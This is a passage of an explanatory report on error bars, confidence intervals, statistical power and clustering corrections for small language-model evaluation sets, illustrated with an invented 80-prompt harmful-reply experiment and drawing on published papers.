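# Error bars and statistical power for small language-model evaluation sets

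## What a score on a small test set measures

A language-model evaluation is a set of items (questions, prompts or tasks) with a rule for scoring the model's answer to each. Often the score is either one or zero, based on whether the answer is correct, for example, or whether it is harmful. The average of those scores is the model's rate. Researchers compare rates to choose between models or to decide whether a change in training had the intended effect.

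A score of 30% on 80 items depends on the model, on which 80 items are in the test, and on what the model happened to write in that run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats evaluations as experiments, and criticizes the field for treating them as contests for the highest number. Miller gives an example with two invented models. One leads the other by 2.5 percentage points on 5,000 mathematics problems and trails it by 3.1 points on 164 programming tasks. In Miller's analysis, only the smaller difference, on mathematics, is distinguishable from chance, because 164 tasks are too few to measure a 3.1-point difference reliably.

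### The population behind the items

Treating an evaluation as an experiment requires an assumption about where the questions came from. Miller assumes that they are a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, which is unseen and possibly infinite. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the same work, calls this population the "question universe". The quantity of interest is then the model's average score over the whole universe. The average score on the test is an estimate of it that depends on which questions were drawn. Under this assumption, conclusions from one test should generally also hold on a new test with the same spread of difficulty.

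For most claims, it is reasonable to treat the test items as a sample from a larger set. A team that tests a chatbot on 80 dangerous requests cares mainly about how it will handle the other requests users will send. The exceptions are cases where only the listed items matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving-theory test whose questions are public and specific open problems, such as P versus NP in computer science. Similarly, a team that has promised to fix 80 particular prompts from user complaints has no need to estimate the results on another 80.

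The same answers can be used to estimate a model's accuracy on the listed items or over the wider population of items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of items. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of physics, chemistry and biology questions, but not in generalized accuracy. "A beats B on this benchmark" is thus a weaker claim than "A is better at this kind of question" and needs less evidence.

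Real benchmarks are rarely random draws. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark. They agree that a benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a larger conceptual set, but only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for even part of their items. Only 7.0% used random sampling alone, while 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. The review uses AIME, a mathematics competition, to show what can go wrong. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a score on them would not predict performance on larger numbers.

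A confidence interval accounts for the luck of a random draw, but not for bias in how the prompts were chosen. A researcher can, however, accurately describe the population the prompts represent. If a project keeps only the prompts on which an earlier model misbehaved, its population is the prompts that would pass the same filter, and the rate it measures is weak evidence about ordinary requests.

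A score contains two kinds of random variation. Data noise arises because the test set could have held other, equally good items. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same item differently on different tries. Wang gives an example with only data noise. Models A and B answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. A gets 50 right and B gets 52. This two-question gap is not reliable evidence that B is better, because a fresh set of 100 questions from the same population would typically move A's count by about 5.

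### Standard errors, intervals and tests

In Wang's example, Model A's rate is 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone would produce.

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For model A, it runs from about 40% to 60%, roughly two standard errors either way. The 95% describes the method over many test sets, not the probability that this one range contains the true value. A range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a prior opinion, is a credible interval. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, considers the distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions. Arawjo is more concerned that when AI companies draw error bars,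 they tend to extend them by one standard error each way, often without a label. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time. Model A's would run from 45% to 55%, and many readers would take that for nearly the whole range of possible values.

The null hypothesis is that there is no real difference, for instance that A and B have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If A and B were equally good and their successes unrelated, a gap of two or more questions in 100 would occur about four times in five. A two-question gap therefore has a p-value of about 0.8 and is hardly evidence that either is better. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

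A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists. At the usual threshold, 100 separate comparisons between equally good models would produce about five. A false negative is a real difference that the test misses. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) suppose that 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 25 people would reach significance only about 30% of the time, while a study of 100 would do so more than 80% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power. With 25 people, a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the systems are equally good.

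### Why the sets stay small

More items would reduce data noise, but an item hard enough to tell strong models apart can take an expert days to write or a machine hours to run. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a test of contract review. Law students labelled its 510 documents and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, at an estimated cost of around $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, which then held around 300 problems. MLE Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions, and the AIME set the paper counts has 15 problems.

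Running a large test set also costs money. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) cites a figure of over 4,000 GPU hours, or over $10,000 in fees, to evaluate a single model on HELM, a broad collection of tests. To reduce the number of questions needed, it uses a curated subset of 100 from MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, and estimates a model's accuracy on the whole of MMLU with an average error under 2%. This error is the distance to the model's score on MMLU's own questions, and does not include the uncertainty about the population of questions they represent.

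Even a large benchmark can have few items that bear on a specific question. FrontierMath's problems fell into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. LiveBench, which replaces its tasks regularly, averaged 55 items per task. Bowyer and colleagues argue that items from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution, so an analyst cannot use the size of the whole set to justify an interval that assumes they do. In their view, each sub-task needs a separate analysis based on its own few dozen items.

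The best-known recent case comes from METR, an organisation that tests how much work AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task length at which each model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and METR fits a curve of success against it to produce the estimate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, launches six runs of the model on each, and needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation.

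In May 2026, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). Without the interval, readers could not have seen how uncertain the estimate was. METR's suite had 228 tasks, but only five of them were 16 hours or longer. Six runs on each of those five make 30 attempts, but still at only five tasks. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

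### How rarely researchers test for chance

METR is unusual in reporting an interval. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That count is generous because a paper could qualify with an error bar and no test.

The 16% figure comes from a review of papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. A language model did part of the initial screening, and one expert coded most of the papers alone. On the 46 papers that two people read independently, their agreement across the whole questionnaire was only moderate. The true share is still unlikely to be a majority, but the figure covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, not the many later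 papers that use them.

Dror and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, surveyed 2017 papers from two leading outlets and found that researchers often ignored or misused significance tests. Card and colleagues (2020) studied statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. On WNLI, a language-understanding test with 147 items, they estimated that a new model would need to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points to give a significance test 80% power, but the improvements researchers had claimed averaged 1.7 points. Miller (2024) extended this work to large language models with error-bar formulas based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) found that these formulas usually give error bars that are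 too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

### A worked example

This report applies each method to the same invented example. Researchers on a two-week alignment project test whether a change in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) reduces harmful replies. They write 16 scenario templates and make 5 variants of each, for a total of 80 prompts. The baseline model and the changed model each answer every prompt once, and a grader marks each reply as harmful or harmless.

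The baseline gives 24 harmful replies, a rate of 30%. The changed model gives 14, a rate of 17.5%. Because both models answered the same prompts, the results also fit into a table of joint outcomes:

| | Changed model harmful | Changed model harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline harmful | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Baseline harmless | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Total | 14 | 66 | 80 |

The drop of 12.5 percentage points amounts to 10 of the 80 prompts. The two models had the same outcome on 58 prompts, so all the evidence for the change comes from the other 22, of which 16 favoured it and 6 went against it. The null hypothesis is that the change makes no difference to the rate of harmful replies in the population of prompts. The team would adopt a change that does nothing if the test gave a false positive, and reject one that works if it gave a false negative.

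The researchers also have to decide whether the population they mean is further variants of the same 16 templates or new scenarios of the same general kind. Most readers of the project would care about new scenarios, but the 80 prompts come from only 16 templates, so they provide less evidence about new scenarios than their number suggests.

The 17.5% comes from a single trained model. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed would produce a different model with its own harmful-reply rate, and testing one model on these 80 prompts cannot show how much that rate varies between seeds. Wang lists the training seed as a further source of noise and warns that, over a small number of training steps, the noise can exceed the signal. Every interval for this example, here and later, applies only to the one model that was tested.

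## Confidence intervals for a single rate

The baseline model in the worked example gave 24 harmful replies to 80 prompts, a rate of 30%. Authors usually compute a confidence interval for a rate like this with a formula based on the central limit theorem. The formula works well on large sets with mid-range rates, but badly on small sets and when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Many safety evaluations produce rates near these extremes because the behaviour they test for is often rare.

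### The textbook interval and where it breaks

Score each reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p be the true rate. A score of 1 occurs with probability p and lies 1 − p above the mean. A score of 0 occurs with probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance of one score, its average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the central limit theorem's bell curve, 95% of such averages lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Nobody knows the true p, so the formula uses the observed rate instead:

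observed rate ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. For the baseline, p is 0.30 and n is 80, which gives a standard error of 5.1 percentage points and an interval from 20.0% to 40.0%.

The square-root formula applies only to scores of 0 or 1. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used it for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide. For fractional scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n.

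The interval assumes that the average approximately follows a bell curve and that the observed rate is close enough to the true one to give the right standard error. Both approximations get worse as n shrinks or as the rate nears 0% or 100%. If a model gives no harmful replies in 50 tries, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 50 tries can't rule out the behaviour. If it gives one harmful reply in 20, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. The lower limit falls below zero whenever the observed rate is above 0% but under 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), which is about 16% for 20 items and 4.6% for 80. In the worked example, one, two or three harmful replies would therefore produce a negative limit.

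Both faults occur in real results. Bowyer and colleagues plotted intervals for several language models on a 20-question test of tool use, in which a model must spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one per letter. Some of the textbook intervals had zero width, and others extended past the end of the scale. The same happened with models' first attempts at the 15 problems of a 2025 AIME exam.

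Low coverage is harder to notice than an impossible limit, because the interval looks ordinary. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the test has 20 items. In 36% of such tests the model gives no harmful replies, so the interval collapses to zero and misses the true rate. In a few others it gives five or more, and the interval lies wholly above 5%. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. With 100 items, coverage is about 88% for a true rate of 5% and 94% for a true rate of 50%, so there is no single value of n above which the formula becomes safe. Bowyer and colleagues say they worded their paper's title ("Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints") to avoid suggesting one.

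### Four alternatives

The Wilson score interval, published in 1927, still uses the bell curve approximation but doesn't compute the standard error from the observed rate. Instead, it computes a standard error for each possible true rate and includes that rate in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors.

In the worked example, a candidate of 20% has a standard error of 4.5 points. The observed 30% is 2.2 standard errors away, so Wilson's method rejects 20%, which the textbook interval just includes. A candidate of 40% has a standard error of 5.5 points, and the observed rate is only 1.8 standard errors away, so 40% stays in with room to spare. Solving for the candidates that only just pass gives a quadratic equation, whose solutions are the two limits (z stands for 1.96):

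(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 24 harmful replies out of 80, the limits are 21.1% and 40.8%. The centre of the interval is 30.9%, the rate after adding about 1.9 harmful and 1.9 harmless replies to the sample. These additions pull the centre towards 50%, keep both limits between 0% and 100%, and prevent the interval from having zero width.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, also avoids the bell curve. It uses the exact binomial probabilities, which give the chance of each possible count of harmful replies for a given true rate. Its lower limit, 20.3%, is the true rate at which 24 or more harmful replies in 80 would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit, 41.3%, is the rate at which 24 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, which is why statisticians call the interval exact. But because counts are whole numbers,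 coverage is rarely exactly 95% and usually higher, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the distribution after the test is Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures), where a "success" is a harmful reply. For the baseline, this is Beta(25, 57). Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 21.1% to 40.8%, which matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

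The exact lower limit also comes from a Beta distribution, Beta(24, 57), and the upper limit from Beta(25, 56). Each distribution counts one fewer reply than the uniform-prior posterior, Beta(25, 57), and the missing reply would have pulled the limit inwards. Bowyer and colleagues therefore describe the Clopper-Pearson interval as the credible interval with the uniform prior removed.

A team with good reason to expect a low rate could choose a prior that favours low rates and get a narrower interval. Bowyer and colleagues advise against this as a default, because reliable prior information is usually unavailable and the choice can bias the result. With a uniform prior, teams with the same data report the same interval.

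The percentile bootstrap finds the interval by simulation instead of a formula. It draws 80 scores at random from the 80 observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and records the rate. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded rates as the ends of the interval. For the baseline, these are 16 and 32 harmful replies out of 80, or 20.0% and 40.0%.

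The bootstrap gains very little for yes-or-no scores, although researchers often choose it for small samples because it appears to assume nothing about the shape of the data. The resampled counts follow a binomial distribution with the observed rate as the success probability, so the procedure treats the observed rate as if it were the true one. If all 50 replies are harmless, every resampled reply is harmless too, and the interval has zero width.

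| Method | 24 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 20.0% to 40.0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 21.1% to 40.8% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 20.3% to 41.3% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 21.1% to 40.8% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 20.0% to 40.0% | 0% to 15.0% | 0% to 0% |

For a result of 24 out of 80, the choice of method moves either limit of the interval by at most 1.3 percentage points, which is too little to change anyone's view of the baseline. The choice matters more for one harmful reply in 20, where whether a true rate of 20% is still plausible depends on the method.

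The changed model's 14 harmful replies give a Wilson interval of 10.7% to 27.3%, which overlaps the baseline's. Testing whether the two rates differ requires an interval for the difference, not a check for overlap. All five methods treat the 80 prompts as independent draws. If variants of one template tend to get similar replies, the intervals are too narrow for a claim about new scenarios.

### How much precision a given number of items buys

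The next table gives half the width of the 95% Wilson interval, in percentage points. A team can use it before writing any prompts by looking up its best guess at the rate.

| Items | Observed rate 5% | Observed rate 20% | Observed rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

(A rate of 5% on 50 items would be 2.5 replies, so that entry lies between two possible results.)

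Narrowing a confidence interval takes many more items. Going from 50 items to 200 roughly halves the width, and going from 20 to 500 divides it by between four and six. A set of 100 items places a rate near 50% to within about 10 points either way. That is enough to distinguish a model that fails half the time from one that fails a third of the time, but not to reliably detect a change of five points.

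The half-widths shrink at low rates, but the uncertainty relative to the rate grows. Five harmful replies in 100 give an interval of 2.2% to 11.2%. The upper limit is more than five times the lower one and much further from 5%. It is better to print both limits than to write "5% ± 4.5", which misplaces the interval because Wilson's half-width extends from the interval's centre, here 6.7%.

### When the behaviour never appears

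Many safety tests end with no harmful replies. A model whose true rate of harmful replies is θ gives n harmless replies in a row with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. If θ is 2%, 50 harmless replies in a row happen 36% of the time, so seeing them is hardly evidence against a rate of 2%. If θ is 6%, they happen less than 5% of the time.

The highest rate θ still reasonably compatible with n clean tries is the one that makes the probability of a clean run, (1 − θ)ⁿ, equal to 5%. For small θ, (1 − θ)ⁿ is close to e^(−nθ), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so this rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 50 clean tries, the rule gives 6% and the full calculation gives 5.8%.

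The upper limit in the table above is about 7% rather than 6% because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After a run with no failures, that upper limit is about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, which assigns the full 5% chance of error to the possibility that the true rate is higher than the limit. Both methods are legitimate. The one-sided bound suits a claim such as "the rate is below 6%", provided the team decided to make that kind of claim before it saw the results.

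To show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful replies is below 1%, a team needs 299 trials with no harmful replies if it uses a one-sided exact bound, 368 if it uses a two-sided exact interval, and 381 if it uses a two-sided Wilson interval. With the one-sided bound, a limit of 5% takes only 59 such trials, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. If one reply is harmful, the one-sided bound of 1% requires 473 trials. A team that planned 299 trials and saw one harmful reply cannot claim the 1% bound. Adding trials until the bound is met would invalidate the calculation, which assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance.

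These totals are numbers of independent prompts. Three hundred rewordings of a handful of scenarios may bound the rate for those scenarios but provide much less evidence about others. A bound of 1% can also be too loose for a widely used product, because a true rate of 0.9% would still produce about 9,000 harmful replies per million requests.

There is a good case for using the Clopper-Pearson interval when claiming that something is rare, despite its extra width. Its coverage guarantee holds at every true rate, including very low ones, and an upper limit that is slightly too high does less damage to such a claim than one that is too low.

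### How the intervals perform in simulation

Supporters and critics of the textbook formula agree on the mathematics but disagree on how much its errors matter at the sample sizes researchers use. Simulation can settle this, because the person running it knows the true rate and can count how often each interval contains it.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random from between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They built intervals on each data set at 100 nominal confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds. With 100 items, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, built from 10,000 resamples, also had coverage below the nominal level. Wilson's interval and the Beta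 interval came close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes.

At 100 items, the textbook 95% interval misses the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, averaged across true rates. Bowyer and colleagues call the interval's result "a fairly catastrophic failure", which is too strong for that average. But the miss rate varies widely with the true rate, and the formula does worst at the low rates that matter to a researcher studying rare behaviour.

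The comparison also favours the Beta interval, because the simulation drew its true rates from a uniform distribution, which is the prior that the Beta interval assumes. A credible interval has exactly its stated coverage, on average, when the true values come from its own prior. The Beta interval's good result is therefore closer to a check on the code than to evidence about real evaluations. Wilson's interval uses no prior, so its good result is stronger evidence.

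Bowyer and colleagues tested the Beta intervals with a wrong prior. They kept the uniform prior in the analysis but drew the true rates from three narrower distributions, centred on 50%, about 83% and about 17%. The intervals were then too wide, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of items grew. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each, and found much the same behaviour. This answers most of the objection, since slightly wide intervals are a mild fault. But the most extreme fixed rate was 95%, which by symmetry is equivalent to 5%, and the intervals could behave differently at a rate of 1% or 2%.

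*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations at 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. Because the rates were fixed rather than drawn from a distribution, no method benefited from a prior that matched that distribution. The table shows how often each method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate, averaged over the 12 rates, and the coverage at its worst combination of rate and sample size.

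| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

The bootstrap and the textbook formula give almost the same results here, as expected from the binomial argument above. Clopper-Pearson coverage averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%, but its intervals were about a tenth wider than Wilson's.

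The earlier test missed the Beta interval's worst case, which is a true rate of 2% with only 10 items. A single harmful reply then raises the interval's lower limit to 2.3%, so the interval contains the true rate only when there are no harmful replies, which happens 82% of the time. Wilson's interval is safer than the Beta interval for tiny sets and rare behaviour.

Arawjo also ranked the methods by the width of the interval plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which it missed the true rate. The Jeffreys interval came first by a small margin. It is a Beta interval that adds half a reply of each kind to the data, where the uniform prior adds one. Arawjo still recommends Wilson's interval for yes-or-no scores, out of a preference for using non-Bayesian methods throughout. The difference between the two intervals is too small to matter to most users.

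These averages make the textbook formula look worse than it would in typical use. Seven of the 12 rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, whereas only a fifth would be if the rates were drawn uniformly. Arawjo also took random subsets of real benchmark results, treating the model's score on the full benchmark as the truth. Textbook intervals contained that score 84.9% of the time with 15 items and 94.9% with 100. They were also wider on average than in the synthetic tests, which suggests that fewer of the real scores were near 0% or 100%. Bootstrap intervals did about as well, with 95.3% coverage at 100 items. Arawjo's strong advice against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items is therefore most persuasive for sets of 50 or fewer and for extreme rates.

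Wilson's formula does not apply to graded scores, such as a mark from 1 to 5. For these, Arawjo recommends rescaling the scores with a logistic curve before applying the t-interval, the usual small-sample formula. On scores between 0 and 1, this method's coverage averaged 95.1% and never fell below 90.4%, while the ordinary t-interval's coverage fell as low as 37.6%. The smooth bootstrap is an exception to the advice against the bootstrap. Its average coverage for graded scores stayed close to or above 95% at larger sample sizes, though its intervals tended to become too wide.

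Miller's advice to use the normal approximation conflicts with these results less than the papers' titles suggest. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. The smallest evaluation in Miller's example is a real set of 164 programming tasks, and for the invented score of 83.6% on it, the Wilson and textbook limits differ by less than a percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they still disagree with Miller about which method should be the default.

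Wilson's interval is the better default because it does well on small sets and agrees with the textbook interval on large ones. The simpler textbook formula saves almost no effort, since SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson interval from the count and the total. Reporting these numbers alongside the percentage, as in "24 of 80", lets readers compute whichever interval they prefer.

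### What a plotted bar shows

Error bars on a chart can mislead if they show something other than what readers assume. Many published bars extend only one standard error each way, which gives about 68% coverage. For the baseline, such a bar runs from 24.9% to 35.1%, about half the length of the Wilson interval. A reader who took it for a 95% interval would rule out a true rate of 38%, even though that rate is quite consistent with the data.

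Captions often don't make clear whether error bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives several examples. Scale AI, a data-labelling and evaluation company, reports its scores with a plus-or-minus figure that its full leaderboard labels only as a "range". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. In one caption, Anthropic says it computed its bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems", but not which of the two they show. If that phrase means resampling a model's repeated answers to each problem, the bars also leave out data noise.

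If an error bar shows one standard error, doubling its length gives roughly the textbook 95% interval. This works for large sets, but on small ones it has the same faults as the textbook formula. For example, if a model makes no errors on 50 items, the estimated standard error is zero, so the doubled bar still has zero length.

Printing the standard error in brackets under each score, as Miller does, avoids the confusion in a table, provided the bracketed figure is labelled. On a chart, a 95% interval is better because it is closer to what readers assume a bar means. Even then, readers tend to think that every value inside the bar is possible and every value outside it is ruled out. Arawjo suggests bars that stay solid over the 95% interval and fade out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits. With ordinary bars, one line under the chart is enough: "Bars show 95% Wilson intervals; 80 prompts, one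 reply to each."

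## Items that share a source

The 80 prompts in the worked example are five variants of each of 16 templates. Suppose one template is a request for help with reading a partner's private messages. If the baseline model gives harmful replies to four of its variants, it will probably give one to the fifth too, so the fifth prompt adds little information. The team has therefore made only 16 draws from the population of scenarios, rather than the 80 it would have made with unrelated prompts.

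The loss depends on how similar the outcomes are within each template. The set would provide as much information as 16 independent prompts if all five variants always had the same outcome, and as much as 80 if the variants were no more alike than unrelated prompts. Most sets fall between these extremes.

### The clustered standard error

A cluster is a group of items with a common source, here a template. For clustered items, Miller recommends a correction that social scientists developed, the clustered standard error. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

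clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, and s̄ is the average score. The scores sᵢ and sⱼ belong to two different items in the same cluster. The sum runs over all such pairs in all clusters and counts each pair twice, once in each order.

For the baseline, s̄ is 0.30, so a harmful reply is 0.7 above the average and a harmless one is 0.3 below it. Two harmful replies to the same template contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, two harmless ones contribute 0.09, and a mixed pair contributes −0.21. These products would average zero if replies were independent, leaving the ordinary standard error. If variants tend to agree, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the standard error grows.

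An equivalent method is to add up the deviations within each cluster, square each total, sum the squares, take the square root, and divide by n. Suppose five of the 16 templates had no harmful replies, four had one, three had two, two had three, and two had four. That makes 24 harmful replies, or 1.5 per template. The squared differences from 1.5 sum to 30, so the standard error is √30/80, or 6.8 percentage points, compared with 5.1 from the ordinary formula. If the replies were independent, only about three templates would have had no harmful replies, and usually none would have had four.

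### The design effect

A team that hasn't run its test yet has no scores to put into Miller's formula, but it can make a guess at the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters and not within them. The product of two deviations from the same cluster averages ρ × p(1 − p), where p is the rate. With m items per cluster, each item has m − 1 partners, so the variance of the average becomes

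p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a standard tool in survey sampling. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated items that would provide the same precision.

If ρ is 0.2 in the worked example, which is close to what the invented split above would give, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 and the effective sample size is 80/1.8, or about 44. The standard error of the baseline rate rises from 5.1 to 6.9 points, and the textbook interval widens from 20.0%–40.0% to 16.5%–43.5%.

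Even this interval is slightly too narrow. The multiplier 1.96 is exact only when the standard error is known, but the team has to estimate the variation between templates from 16 templates. The t distribution allows for that extra uncertainty. With 15 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of templates, its multiplier is 2.13, and the interval runs from 15.3% to 44.7%. This is nearly 50% wider than the interval that ignores the templates.

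| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Half-width with t (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 80 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 67 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 44 | 6.9 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 27 | 8.9 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 16 | 11.5 | 24.4 |

With the effective sample size and 2.13 in place of 1.96, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 17.8% to 45.9%. This is a reasonable way to keep the interval between 0% and 100% when rates are low, but it has no exact justification. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic, because the design effect corrects only the variance, not the whole distribution of possible counts.

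All of this applies to claims about new scenarios. For a claim about further variants of the same 16 templates, differences between templates add no uncertainty. With ρ at 0.2, the standard error would then be about 4.6 points, slightly less than the ordinary formula gives.

### How strong the clustering is in practice

Miller computed both kinds of standard error from Anthropic models' results on three evaluations. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The last column is a rough calculation from Miller's figures, assuming that all clusters in an evaluation are the same size.

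| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but an effective sample of about 1,000, compared with 2,900 for RACE-H. Miller concludes that the published intervals for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

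Automatically generated questions can be even more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.91. The resulting design effect of about 40 reduces roughly 5,000 questions to an effective sample of about 130. For a model that gets 75% right, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

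### Why the corrections fail with few clusters

The clustered formula estimates the variation between clusters from each score's deviation from the sample average. Because the same clusters determine that average, the estimate is too low on average. If all 80 prompts came from one template, the deviations would sum to zero, making the clustered standard error zero even if ρ were high. With k clusters of equal size, the estimated variance averages (k − 1)/k of the true variance, which is half for two clusters and 94% for 16.

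The estimated standard error is also noisy, typically off by about 18% in either direction with 16 clusters. The t multiplier compensates for this noise by increasing as the number of clusters falls, from 2.13 for 16 clusters to 3.18 for four and 12.7 for two. With two clusters, the interval is much too narrow without the t multiplier and too wide to be useful with it.

The cluster bootstrap has the same problem. It resamples whole templates, keeping all the variants of each one it draws. With a single template, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. With two, half the resamples contain the same template twice. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious version, the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the items within each cluster. The paper tests a variant that adds one made-up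 cluster to the data before resampling, too. Resampling within clusters widens the interval, but it adds no information about how a new template would differ from those already in the set.

### A test on real benchmarks

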